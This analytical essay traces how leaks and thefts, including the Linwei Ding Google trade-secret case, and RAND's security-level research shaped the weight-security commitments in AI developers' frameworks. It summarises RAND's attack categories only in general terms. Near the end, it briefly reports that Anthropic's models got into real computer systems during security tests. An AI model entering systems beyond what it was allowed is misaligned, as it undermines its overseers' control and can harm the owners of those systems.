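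Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage counts, arguing that no government had sponsored or coordinated the theft and that he had not disclosed the secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria refused, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). He ruled that prosecutors did not have to prove sponsorship or disclosure, only that Ding had intended or known that his theft would benefit a foreign government.

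Chhabria already doubted that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese state, rather than himself through an opportunity the state was providing. He still considered the evidence enough for the case to go ahead, because an internal memo suggested that Zhisuan wanted public universities and city governments as customers.

### The verdict and the acquittal

At the January 2026 trial, prosecutors relied on what Ding had written and done in late 2023. He had cited national AI policies in a presentation for investors, and had applied to a government-sponsored programme in Shanghai that recruits people with foreign expertise. In the application, he promised to help bring China's computing infrastructure to an international level. Prosecutors also presented evidence that he planned to help two government-controlled entities with an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

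The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts on 29 January, after an 11-day trial. In the Justice Department's announcement, an FBI official said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government" and called this the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

The weakness in the espionage case was that the copying prosecutors charged as theft ended in April 2023, while their evidence of a plan to work with state bodies came from the following autumn. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* describes a June 2026 hearing at which Judge Chhabria said he found it very hard to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did months later.

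Prosecutors answered that Ding could have conceived the whole plan, including the partnership with state bodies, as early as May 2022. They also argued that his download of the documents to his own computer in December 2023, when the evidence of his intent was stronger, was part of the same continuing crime. Chhabria replied that they had not presented the December download to the jury as a theft of trade secrets. The argument about the download might have been stronger if they had built the trial around it.

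On 29 June the judge upheld the theft convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes his finding of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the documents. On 20 August the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the ruling, in which he wrote that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give it any secrets. He thought the evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023.

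It would therefore be wrong to call the case proven state espionage. Prosecutors had to show only that Ding knew or intended that a government would benefit, not that one had directed him, and the judge found that no rational jury could have been sure even of that. The acquittal does not prove that no Chinese official knew of Ding's plans, but the case is much better evidence that an ambitious employee may steal for a start-up than that Beijing had an agent inside Google.

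### The sentence and what followed

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Business Today gives the same prison term but puts the fine at $25,000. The prison term is far below the ten-year maximum for each count. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his August ruling, quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, which may help explain why he was lenient.

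Ding is appealing against his remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors can appeal against the acquittal but do not appear to have announced that they will.

On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions over the case on five Chinese entities: Zhisuan; the company that runs MiraclePlus; two of its funds; and a business owned by one of those funds. The law it used covers foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, and does not require a finding that a government was behind the theft.

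Two months after the acquittal, some coverage, such as China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), still described Ding as convicted of economic espionage. Anyone citing the case as a reason for stronger security should check whether a source relies on the January verdict or the August ruling.

### Would limits on access to weights have stopped him?

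Google found the main set of Ding's uploads around 29 December 2023, before the public knew about the case and about 20 weeks before Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, published the first Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. The case could have influenced the framework, though the people drafting it may not have known the details while the FBI was investigating. Other developers could have learned of the case in March 2024.

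Google DeepMind did not mention Ding in that framework. The part closest to his case is the "lockdown of unilateral access", which stopped people outside the core research team from opening raw weights alone unless they had a business need.

The rule covered only weights, so it would not have protected the documents Ding took. It would also be hard to extend to designs that engineers need to read all day.

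The rule is more relevant to a hypothetical employee in Ding's position who wanted to steal weights instead. Ding worked on infrastructure, so he might have counted as outside the core research team. But his job was to make the machines that train and run models work efficiently, and someone with that job might well have been able to claim a business need. The lockdown would have made theft harder but not impossible.

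His method would not have worked on weights, because weight files are far too large to paste into a note-taking program. But Google's slow response to its own records would matter in a theft of weights too. Google logged suspicious transfers, accepted his written promise that he had deleted the transferred files, and let him keep his access while he prepared to leave.

A policy written in response to Ding's theft might have limited who could open sensitive designs, required consistent labels, blocked uploads to personal accounts, and made a team responsible for checking unusual transfers against employees' foreign travel and outside jobs. RAND later recommended several similar measures for algorithmic secrets. Google may have introduced some of these measures internally after the theft, but its 2024 framework did not promise them.

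Google DeepMind's second framework is stronger evidence that the case had little influence on its published policy. The company released it on 4 February 2025, the same day prosecutors filed the superseding indictment. The timing must have been a coincidence, but the company had known about the theft for more than a year. The framework still recommended only RAND's second security level for models that people could misuse for weapons or cyberattacks, although protection against insiders starts at the third level of RAND's scale.

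### Anthropic excludes more insiders, May 2025

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, listed the company's own employees among the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded "sophisticated insiders" from that requirement.

Anthropic used the phrase for insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request additional access to them, whether or not they are trained spies. The standard still covered the threat from ordinary employees with no route to those systems.

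Ding's case shows how broad the exclusion is. Few people would call a theft carried out with Apple Notes sophisticated, and the judge plainly did not. But Ding helped build the software for machines that train and run Google's models, and an Anthropic employee with a similar job would probably fall under the exclusion, however clumsy the attempt.

Anthropic did not cite the Ding case as a reason for the change. In 2024 it justified excluding state attackers by arguing that the model should add little to the harm they could already do. That argument applies poorly to a software engineer, who could sell the weights to someone less skilled or publish them.

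A more practical explanation is that insiders with this kind of access are very hard to stop. On 22 May, eight days after version 2.2 took effect, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3. The company may have wanted to remove a requirement it could not be confident of meeting. If so, it avoided making a promise it might break, but it also loosened the rule shortly before the rule would first have applied to a model.

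Anthropic relaxed its security standard 14 months after the indictment, when developers already knew that prosecutors had accused a Google employee of copying secrets undetected for a year. Anthropic would have been an unlikely company to do this if the case had persuaded the industry to take insiders more seriously in its published policies.

### Google DeepMind adds insiders, April 2026

Google DeepMind made its clearest promise on insiders 27 months after Google discovered the theft, when it introduced "Security Level 2+" in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). This level starts from RAND's second level and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state.

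The examples most relevant to insiders are dedicated insider risk teams, and background checks and identity verification for people with sensitive access. Others include tests that imitate skilled hacking groups and a 24-hour incident response team. The company recommends the level for models that could cause severe harm by helping with mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation.

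The wording gives Google DeepMind a lot of discretion. The extra measures "may include, for example" those on its list, and the company can decide that other security is adequate. Measures to prevent unilateral access appear only at level 3, which the company recommends once a model has substantially accelerated AI development. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon would therefore be protected by an insider risk team, but not necessarily by a rule against one employee accessing the weights alone.

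Google DeepMind also writes in version 3.1 that the risks of "insider misuse" need no safeguards beyond existing background checks and access restrictions. This most likely refers to employees who use a dangerous model to do harm, not employees who steal its weights, because it appears in the part of the policy on safeguards for models in use. It therefore probably doesn't contradict the new level, although an employee who stole the weights could also use them to do harm.

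Of the new measures, a background check when Google hired Ding would probably have found nothing, because he began copying files three years later. An insider risk team might have caught him if it had noticed that he was regularly uploading files to a personal account and also spending months in China. But prosecutors said that Google already used automated tools and human analysts to look for malicious activity, so the new level may describe practices that the company had in some form before 2026. It also still applies to weights, not to chip designs.

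Google DeepMind gave little explanation for adding insiders. It wrote more about why it had not gone further, mostly repeating its reasons from 2025. On its website, it presented the update's main change as the new tracked capability levels, which apply to risks that are significant but not yet severe.

In the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI researcher welcomed the higher standard as especially valuable at a time when more people recognise insider threats as a serious risk for AI companies. That account of the background is plausible, and the Ding trial may well have contributed to the growing concern, but the researcher does not attribute the higher standard to the trial.

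The trial could have had some influence on version 3.1, which Google DeepMind published eleven weeks after the jury convicted Ding on every count and four months before the judge overturned half of the convictions. The trial had just let the defence describe in public loose labels and documents that 160,000 people could open. Google had a new reason to show that it took the threat from insiders seriously, even though it had known the facts of the theft since 2023 and had revised the framework twice without adding such measures.

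Timing is still the only evidence linking Ding's case to version 3.1. That link is more plausible than the one to the 2024 framework, because insider risk teams fit what went wrong at Google and limits on access to raw weights mostly do not. But companies had promised programmes against insider threats before Google caught Ding in December 2023. Google and others did so in the White House commitments that July, and Anthropic made its own promise in September.

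## Did think-tank warnings change the frameworks?

Developers cited RAND's research on protecting weights in their policies, but did not mention the LLaMA leak, the breach at OpenAI or the Ding case. Anthropic drew on the research in September 2023, before RAND had published any of it, and Google DeepMind referred to RAND's security levels two weeks before the final report came out. Gladstone AI, a small US company, gave a more alarming warning in an action plan for the State Department in early 2024, but no framework appears to cite it. Nearly half the experts RAND interviewed worked for leading AI companies, so some of the advice that developers took from RAND may have come from their own staff.

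### How RAND did the work

RAND published an interim report in October 2023 and announced the final one on 30 May 2024. Sella Nevo, who directs a RAND centre on biological threats and emerging technologies, led the team of six. The other members were four RAND colleagues and Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs, a security company.

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security, and four more used to work at such companies. The rest were six government specialists in national security, six prominent people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats.

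Many of these experts then received a draft list of attack methods, estimates of how often each would succeed, and several versions of the security levels. They could ask for additions or changes, and some also met in workshops to argue about the estimates. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo said that the project took more than a year and also drew on several hundred written sources.

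People at the AI developers could read much of RAND's thinking long before the public could, so companies did not have to wait for the final report to use it in their policies.

### From methods of attack to security levels

The authors began by listing ways to steal weights. They had found about 40 by the time of the interim report, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, and the final report has 38, in nine classes. In general terms, an attacker can:

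- exploit flaws in software
- steal or guess passwords
- defeat the system that controls access
- go around that system, for example by finding a forgotten copy
- exploit weaknesses peculiar to AI software, or learn about the weights from a model's answers
- intercept data from networks or equipment
- get into the building
- tamper with a supplier's products
- recruit, bribe or threaten people

The paper usually included a method only if there was a known case of someone using it. The exceptions were new methods that most of the experts who commented thought likely, and a few advanced ones that several experts said governments had used in secret.

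Next they sorted attackers into five categories by resources. For each method and category, the experts estimated the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with ordinary defences, scoring it from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%).

These scores helped determine the security levels. A defence normally belongs at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for the method it is meant to stop. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for the two weakest categories of attacker but 4 for criminal syndicates and insiders, so defences against it start at SL3. Training an agent to get a job at the company scores 1 for everyone below the leading state groups, which score 3, so defences against that start at SL4. Further consultation also led to adjustments, so the scale reflects organised expert judgment, not a formula.

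The table combines RAND's levels with the rough figures Nevo gave for each category of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Resources for one operation | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multi-factor login and a log of access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, and mandatory outside reviews |
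| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Dozens of people and up to $1 million, or an employee who already has access | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying harder, and two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Leading state groups in their standard operations | Hundreds of people, up to $10 million | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and four independent layers |
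| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Perhaps thousands of people and $1 billion | A completely isolated network, and eight independent layers |

Each security level (SL) includes all the measures in the levels below it. RAND thought that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

If an attacker has a one in ten chance of getting through any single layer of security, the chance of getting through two is one in a hundred, and through four it is one in ten thousand. This holds only if getting through one layer does not make getting through the next more likely. A state that has collected dozens of unknown software flaws may be able to break several layers in one operation, which is why RAND asked for so many layers at the highest security level.

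The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about almost everything at the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that past attacks had disproved the claim that standard industry practice was enough, but that he also knew of information states had wanted and failed to get. A company's promise to meet SL2 is therefore fairly well understood, while even specialists would argue about what SL4 requires.

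### The urgent recommendations

RAND picked out eight measures as urgent. It thought developers could carry out most of them within about a year, and it wrote that leading AI organisations had not yet fully done so:

- write a security plan that covers all the likely ways of stealing weights
- keep every copy on a small number of monitored systems
- reduce the number of people with access
- make it harder to extract weights through the software that staff use
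- set up programmes against insider threats
- build several layers of defence
- hire skilled outsiders to imitate realistic attackers
- use confidential computing, which protects the weights even while a chip is working with them

Nevo used a calculation to explain why the number of people with access matters. If a company gives 50 employees full access to the weights, and its chief executive is 98% sure that each one is trustworthy, the chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%. The chance that at least one would steal the weights is about 64%. With ten employees, it falls to about 18%.

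The 98% figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that employees decide independently. But even a company that trusts its staff more than this would reduce its risk by giving fewer of them access to the file.

Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless a company cut the number of authorized people to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND suggested that better software could reduce this disagreement by letting researchers run experiments on a model without being able to copy it, which would make them much less of a risk.

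### Did RAND's evidence include the LLaMA leak?

RAND mentioned the LLaMA leak but hardly relied on it. A footnote to the introduction's count of irreversible leaks cites one news article about LLaMA and another about a model from Mistral, a French developer. The leak is not among the many real attacks RAND used to show that its 38 methods were practical.

When Rodriguez and Harris asked Nevo about the leak of Meta's model, he said the company had been giving it to "pretty much anyone who asked nicely" and had planned to release it openly anyway. He said people learned from the leak how easily they could remove a model's safeguards, but "from a security standpoint, this was not a major event". He thought much the same of the Mistral leak. Mistral's chief executive had blamed a customer's overenthusiastic employee and said the company had distributed the model to customers quite openly.

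Most of RAND's evidence came from outside AI. One example was the SolarWinds hack, which Nevo attributed to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers tampered with updates to a widely used program for managing networks. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and the hackers chose more than 200 of them to spy on, including Microsoft and several US government departments. They had access for about 14 months before anyone caught them. The case is relevant to AI developers because they too depend on software from hundreds of suppliers, and Nevo considered machine-learning software unusually insecure.

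RAND's evidence on insiders came from espionage cases such as those of Ana Montes, who passed US intelligence to Cuba, and Hanjuan Jin, a Motorola engineer accused of sending confidential material to China. Its examples of insiders do not include Ding, although prosecutors had unsealed the charges against him 12 weeks before the final report. RAND could not have cited the breach at OpenAI, which was still secret. An interviewee might have mentioned the breach in confidence, but there is no evidence of that.

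Developers therefore learned little from RAND about the incidents of 2023 and early 2024. If those incidents influenced the frameworks, they must have done so mainly through other sources.

### How RAND's measures got into Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, contains the earliest and clearest citation. In the last appendix, Anthropic wrote that its summary of security measures "is based on a forthcoming report" by Nevo, Lahav and others, and promised to publish a fuller list of its measures once that report was out. RAND did not publish its interim report until October.

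Several of Anthropic's measures support the citation because they match, sometimes almost word for word, items in the final report that RAND published eight months later.

| Levels | Anthropic, September 2023 | RAND, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-2 and SL2 | "regulate weight copies on company networks" | "Regulation and monitoring of weight copies across the organization network" |
| ASL-3 and SL3 | "the number of inferences for each set of credentials" | "Limitations on the number of inferences using the same credentials" |
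| ASL-3 and SL3 | "Model interactions that could bypass monitoring must be avoided" | "Avoiding model interactions that bypass monitoring or constraints" |
| ASL-3 and SL3 | "enforce security through code" | "Enforcement of security policies through code rather than manual compliance" |

An inference is one run of the model to produce an answer, and limiting the number of inferences makes it harder to copy a model by asking it questions. The measures also appear at matching levels, ASL-2 with SL2 and ASL-3 with SL3. Anthropic must have worked from a draft similar to the final report, and it took specific measures from it as well as general encouragement to be careful.

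This link is documented and strong, because the citation, the timing and the content all support it. But it doesn't show that RAND persuaded Anthropic to make security promises in the first place, since Anthropic had argued for two-party control that July and had already signed the White House commitments.

By October 2024, Anthropic relied on RAND more loosely. In version 2.0, it said it would follow the final report, advice from US and allied security agencies, and general industry standards "where appropriate", a much weaker commitment than "based on".

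Version 2.0 still shows RAND's influence in how it divides attackers. Its ASL-3 standard covers nearly the same attackers that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop, and the states it excludes are ones that RAND also assigns to higher levels.

RAND may therefore have made it easier for Anthropic to loosen its promise about governments. Once RAND's scale had one level for defending against criminals and insiders and a higher one for defending against states, a company could choose the lower level and still describe its security in terms that experts accepted. Anthropic did not give this as its reason, and RAND never advised companies to stop at the lower level.

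Anthropic fell short of RAND's SL3 in one respect when it excluded "sophisticated insiders" in May 2025. RAND described reducing the risk from insiders as a key goal of that level.

### How Google DeepMind used the scale

Google DeepMind also cited RAND before RAND published its final report. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, dated 17 May 2024, gave an approximate RAND equivalent for each of its security levels above the status quo. RAND announced the final report 13 days later.

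This link is also documented, but Google DeepMind seems to have used RAND mainly for comparison. It had its own levels, with their own names and measures, and used the RAND numbers to show readers roughly how strong they were. In *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum called it fortunate that the company had mapped its levels to RAND's, because RAND's report was much more exhaustive.

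Some of the equivalents look generous. Google DeepMind equated "controlled access", its first level above the status quo, with roughly RAND's security level 3 (SL3). SL3 also calls for a programme against insider threats, approval by more than one person for sensitive work with weights, and tests in which outsiders imitate an insider. Google may already have had some of these in place, since it presented its levels as additions to normal practice. But readers could not tell that from the framework, and the rough comparison did not commit Google to everything RAND listed.

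The link became stronger in February 2025, when Google DeepMind replaced its own levels with RAND's. It chose SL2 for models that could help with mass-casualty weapons. RAND had already warned in its report that SL2 was not meant to stop insiders, and that insiders were "one of the biggest risks for a system at this level".

Google DeepMind addressed the gap in April 2026, when it added measures against insiders to SL2 and called the result "Security Level 2+". The Ding trial had ended less than three months earlier, and RAND had identified the same weakness almost two years earlier. Both the warning and the trial may have influenced the decision, or neither may have. Only RAND's scale has a documented link to the new level, and that link doesn't show why Google DeepMind added the measures when it did.

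### Did RAND influence the developers, or the developers RAND?

RAND thanked 18 experts by name, and some of them had close ties to the companies that later cited the report. Jason Clinton was Anthropic's chief information security officer, and Vijay Bolina held the same job at Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano had helped develop the kind of policy that Anthropic modelled its own on, and Anthropic consulted him about its tests for dangerous abilities. RAND also thanked the White House adviser Anne Neuberger.

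Clinton had little need for RAND's warning that weights were valuable. He told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect the file containing Claude's weights. He said Anthropic worried less about losing intellectual property than about irresponsible people getting the technology.

Confidential computing is the clearest sign that industry influenced the think tanks. RAND included it among the urgent measures despite its difficulty, citing "a strong consensus in industry" in its favour. If that consensus existed, people in industry already favoured the idea and RAND passed it on. OpenAI proposed a similar approach on 3 May 2024, almost four weeks before RAND's final report. It might have taken the idea from a draft of the report, thought of it independently or heard about it from chipmakers, and the timing alone does not favour any of these explanations.

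The influence of developers' published policies on RAND is easier to trace. RAND cited Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and wrote that its security levels "align with existing voluntary policies". Those policies already described security partly by the attackers it should stop, and RAND organised its levels the same way. By May 2024, therefore, Anthropic had used RAND's draft, and RAND had adapted its final report to policies like Anthropic's.

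The citations are good evidence that RAND influenced which measures Anthropic listed and how Google DeepMind described its levels. Because of the exchange, they are much weaker evidence that either company would have promised little without RAND. That does not make them misleading. A company's security staff can know what is needed and still fail to get funding, which may be easier to get once an outside organisation has published the same advice. RAND also combined the views of rival companies, officials and independent specialists, which no single developer could easily have done.

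### Gladstone AI's action plan

The State Department commissioned Gladstone AI's plan in late 2022, and the company published it in March 2024. Gladstone AI had four employees and ran technical briefings on AI for government staff. It spoke to more than 200 people for the plan, including officials, outside experts and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta.

The researchers heard that many technical employees at leading developers privately believed their companies could not withstand a sustained attempt at theft by a sophisticated attacker. They concluded that attempts to steal models would probably succeed unless the US government helped the companies directly, if they had not succeeded already.

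Gladstone AI's findings were similar to RAND's. Both teams relied heavily on people inside the companies and concluded that developers were not ready for state-level attackers. But Gladstone AI reported the employees' complaints anonymously and did not identify which company each came from, so readers could not tell whether a complaint described the best-protected developer or the worst, or check it against a company's actual practice. RAND did not attribute comments to individual interviewees either, but readers can judge its list of measures without knowing who suggested each one.

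Gladstone AI's main proposals went far beyond security. It wanted Congress to create a federal AI agency and make it illegal to train models using more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers would need the government's permission to train models above a lower limit. It also wanted officials to consider urgently whether to ban publishing the weights of powerful models, possibly with prison sentences for offenders.

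The plan got wide press coverage, largely for its warning that advanced AI could, in the worst case, threaten human extinction. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the proposed limit on training. The State Department had paid for the work, but the plan carried a notice that it did not represent the views of the department or the government.

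Anthropic's first policy and OpenAI's first framework came out before Gladstone AI's plan, so the plan could not have influenced them. Google DeepMind's first framework came out two months after the plan. Google DeepMind pointed to the UK government's paper on safety practices, METR's work and Anthropic's policy for its general approach, but not to Gladstone AI. Anthropic's October 2024 list of security guidance also omits the plan. The plan's only link to the later frameworks is that it came out before them.

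That grade may understate the plan's influence, because a company would be reluctant to cite a document in which its own staff called its security inadequate. But the employees who complained to Gladstone AI could also have complained to their managers, so the plan's influence would be hard to separate from theirs.

### Why developers adopted a scale and not an alarm

Part of the explanation is that RAND gave developers a way to describe how strong their security should be, which they needed for any framework that ties security to a model's abilities. RAND thought the existing policies lacked concrete plans and presented its levels as a "rough blueprint". Google DeepMind could put "SL2" next to a capability threshold in a table, but it could not have used even a good proposal for a new federal agency in this way.

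RAND also left developers to decide which security level each model needed. It gave measures for each level and acknowledged a lively debate about whether some models needed protection at all. A developer could therefore use the scale without accepting that its next model had to be secure against a foreign government. Gladstone AI's proposals would have moved much of that decision from developers to the state.

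This flexibility made the scale useful to people who disagreed about the danger, including some who rejected the case for secrecy altogether. William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that it was "too late" to worry about leaks, because people already knew how to train models and open weights were everywhere. Nicolas Patry, an engineer at Hugging Face, argued that openness usually improves security because more people can look for flaws. Nevo said the models of the time did not worry him, but he was concerned that models might matter to national security within two years and that the defences could take longer to build.

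Developers responded less clearly to RAND's warning about investment and timing than to its scale of security levels. RAND wrote that if AI advanced rapidly, sufficient security would need investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be". It thought that some defences against the most capable states might take five years to develop, and that companies should start soon. It also wanted most of the eight urgent measures in place within about a year.

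Google DeepMind adopted RAND's security levels without its concrete measures, and in 2024 Anthropic dropped most of its own specific measures from its binding policy. Neither company promised in its framework to complete RAND's eight measures by the date RAND suggested, though both may have been working on them privately.

Developers were more willing to use the RAND report's vocabulary, which left the important decisions to them, than to commit publicly to its timetable. Differences in tone and reputation therefore do not fully explain the contrast with Gladstone AI.

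### What remained of RAND's influence in 2026

RAND's levels were still widely used in 2026, including in Google DeepMind's new level and in the security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic that the *Financial Times* reported in December. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had also extended the levels to algorithmic secrets.

But a company can keep using RAND's scale while promising less. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It recommended some security at RAND's levels to all developers, where readers of earlier versions might have expected Anthropic to commit to it.

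RAND's findings are a partial defence of this change. If SL5 is impossible without help from national security agencies, a company cannot keep a promise to reach it alone. A developer that adopts the strictest measures alone may also fall behind its rivals. But this defence is much weaker for the lower levels. RAND described SL4 as expensive and disruptive but not impossible, and most of its eight urgent measures required neither new technology nor the agreement of competitors.

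## What else could explain the stronger promises?

Developers cited RAND on how to protect weights, but that does not explain why they promised more protection. Leaks and thefts are one possible reason, but the developers' own documents better support three others: governments asked for safety policies, a leaked or stolen model could do more harm than before, and companies had property and reputations to protect. Incidents may still have contributed, because a leak can alarm a senator or help a security team get a bigger budget without being mentioned in a policy.

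### What governments asked for

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 covered "dual-use foundation models", powerful general-purpose models that people could also use for dangerous purposes. According to VentureBeat, the order required developers of these models to give the government documents on who owned and held the weights, and on "the physical and cybersecurity measures taken to protect those model weights".

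The order required companies only to describe their security, and a company with weak protection could comply by describing it truthfully. Still, few managers would want to send the government an embarrassing description, so the order gave them a reason to improve their security first.

The order came too late to explain Anthropic's first policy, which took effect six weeks earlier. OpenAI published its first framework seven weeks after the order, but it had announced four days before the order that a fuller policy was coming. Both companies may have known what the White House was planning, since they had negotiated the voluntary commitments with it that summer.

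President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records. If developers had made the promises mainly because of the reporting duty, they could have started dropping them then. But Google DeepMind published its second framework 15 days later, with a security level for each misuse threshold. OpenAI kept its requirement for hardened security in April, and Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 standard in May. The OpenAI and Anthropic cases are better evidence, because 15 days was too short for Google DeepMind to rewrite its policy. Anthropic did narrow its promise about insiders that May, but it gave no sign that the repeal was the reason.

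The US government's next step on access to models was an order of 2 June 2026. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), it lets developers voluntarily show the government certain advanced models before release, so that officials can assess the risks to cybersecurity and national security.

Security agencies also gave advice. In version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic listed *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, guidance that agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued in April 2024. But Anthropic promised to follow it only "where appropriate", as with RAND's report. Anthropic had also promised more specific measures seven months before the guidance was issued, so the guidance can't have prompted the original promise, though it may have influenced how Anthropic's engineers worked.

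The Seoul commitments of May 2024 affected timing more clearly. The companies that signed them promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Meta published its first framework on 3 February, and Google DeepMind published its second on 4 February. Anthropic wrote that version 2.0 of its framework helped it satisfy the White House and Seoul commitments, and Google DeepMind called the Seoul commitments an important step towards common standards.

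Meta best fits this explanation. It had no framework before Seoul and published one a week before the deadline, almost two years after the LLaMA leak. The deadline explains the timing of Google DeepMind's promises better than their content. The company already had a framework, and four days before the Seoul signing it set a goal of implementing it by early 2025. It may have chosen that date knowing what the commitments would contain.

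Anthropic and Google both signed the Seoul commitments but chose different levels of security for models that could help with mass-casualty weapons, so the commitments evidently let companies decide how strict to be. Government demand is therefore a good explanation for why so many developers published policies, and when, but a poor one for how much protection they promised. One exception is Anthropic's promise in version 2.0 of its policy to notify the US government if a model needs more than ASL-2 protection, which makes sense mainly as a response to government interest.

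### What a stolen model could do

The frameworks tie security to the harm a thief could do with the model. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's framework required its researchers to test models without the safety training that could hide dangerous abilities, because a thief could remove that training. The researchers also left a margin in case someone stole a model after testing and then improved it.

This reasoning led to a decision in May 2025, described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). An earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to stay under ASL-2, but it did somewhat better than its predecessors on tasks that stand in for parts of making a biological weapon. After releasing it, Anthropic decided to give its next top model ASL-3 protection whether or not the tests required it.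 The company wanted the protections ready before it needed them, and it expected to have to correct them after trying them out.

The tests then gave Anthropic a stronger reason to apply ASL-3. Claude Opus 4 was clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the weapons-related tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers told Anthropic that it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold but could not rule it out, so it applied ASL-3 as a precaution and said it might go back to ASL-2 if further test results justified it.

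The new security measures included two-party authorisation, control over what software staff could run on their computers, and limits on how fast data could leave the network. These limits make files as large as the weights slow to copy out.

Anthropic's tests of a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, strengthen the case that capability explains the stronger promises. Sonnet 4 improved more modestly and did not come near the threshold. Both models belonged to Anthropic and faced the same potential thieves in the same month, so only their abilities gave the company a reason to treat them differently. Anthropic had an interest in showing that its policy worked as designed, but its account is specific and fits the rule it had published seven months earlier.

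The tests don't explain why ASL-3 was as strict as it was, or why Anthropic excluded more insiders from its scope eight days before the release. A capability threshold determines when a rule applies, but someone still has to decide what the rule requires, and an incident could have influenced that decision.

A break-in at a rival and a more capable model can each give a company the same reason to spend more on security, so their influence is hard to separate. Suppose a company estimates its expected loss from theft by multiplying the chance of a theft by the harm it would do. With invented figures of a 5% chance each year and $1 billion of harm, the expected loss is $50 million a year. News of the break-in might convince the company that the chance is really 10%, or the more capable model might double the harm to $2 billion. Either change would raise the expected loss to $100 million, so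 a reader can't tell from a stricter promise which estimate changed. Frameworks discuss the harm at length and the chance of theft much less, so an incident could have changed a company's view of the chance with little sign of it in the text.

Anthropic gave model capability as the main reason for a much larger security effort in 2026. In early April its security team prioritised hardening the company's defences over other work, including research where necessary, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The team had concluded that the new model Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that employees were using AI agents on a scale the old controls could not handle. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems holding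 weights or customer data, and blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default.

Anthropic published this account on 31 August, a month after disclosing that its models had got into real computer systems during security tests. It wrote that most of the hardening came before the incidents, though someone who knew only the two publication dates would probably credit the incidents with all of it. Readers could easily make the same mistake about 2023 and 2024, because companies rarely said in which month they had introduced a measure.

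### Property, reputation and rivals

Model weights cost so much to produce that a company would guard them even if it thought them harmless. Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's security chief, played this motive down in 2023. He told VentureBeat that the company cared much more about non-proliferation, or keeping powerful technology away from people who would misuse it, such as criminals, terrorists and state-backed hackers.

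Clinton had good reason to emphasise safety over commercial interest, and most of the measures he would have wanted serve both. The two motives would lead to different measures only for a model that is valuable but not very dangerous. Claude 2 was such a model by Anthropic's own account, and the company protected it anyway, partly because the weights were its intellectual property. Commercial interest therefore mattered below ASL-3. At ASL-3, Anthropic tied extra protection to capabilities in weapons and AI research. A company with purely commercial motives would have had no reason to do this and might instead have protected whichever models earned the most.

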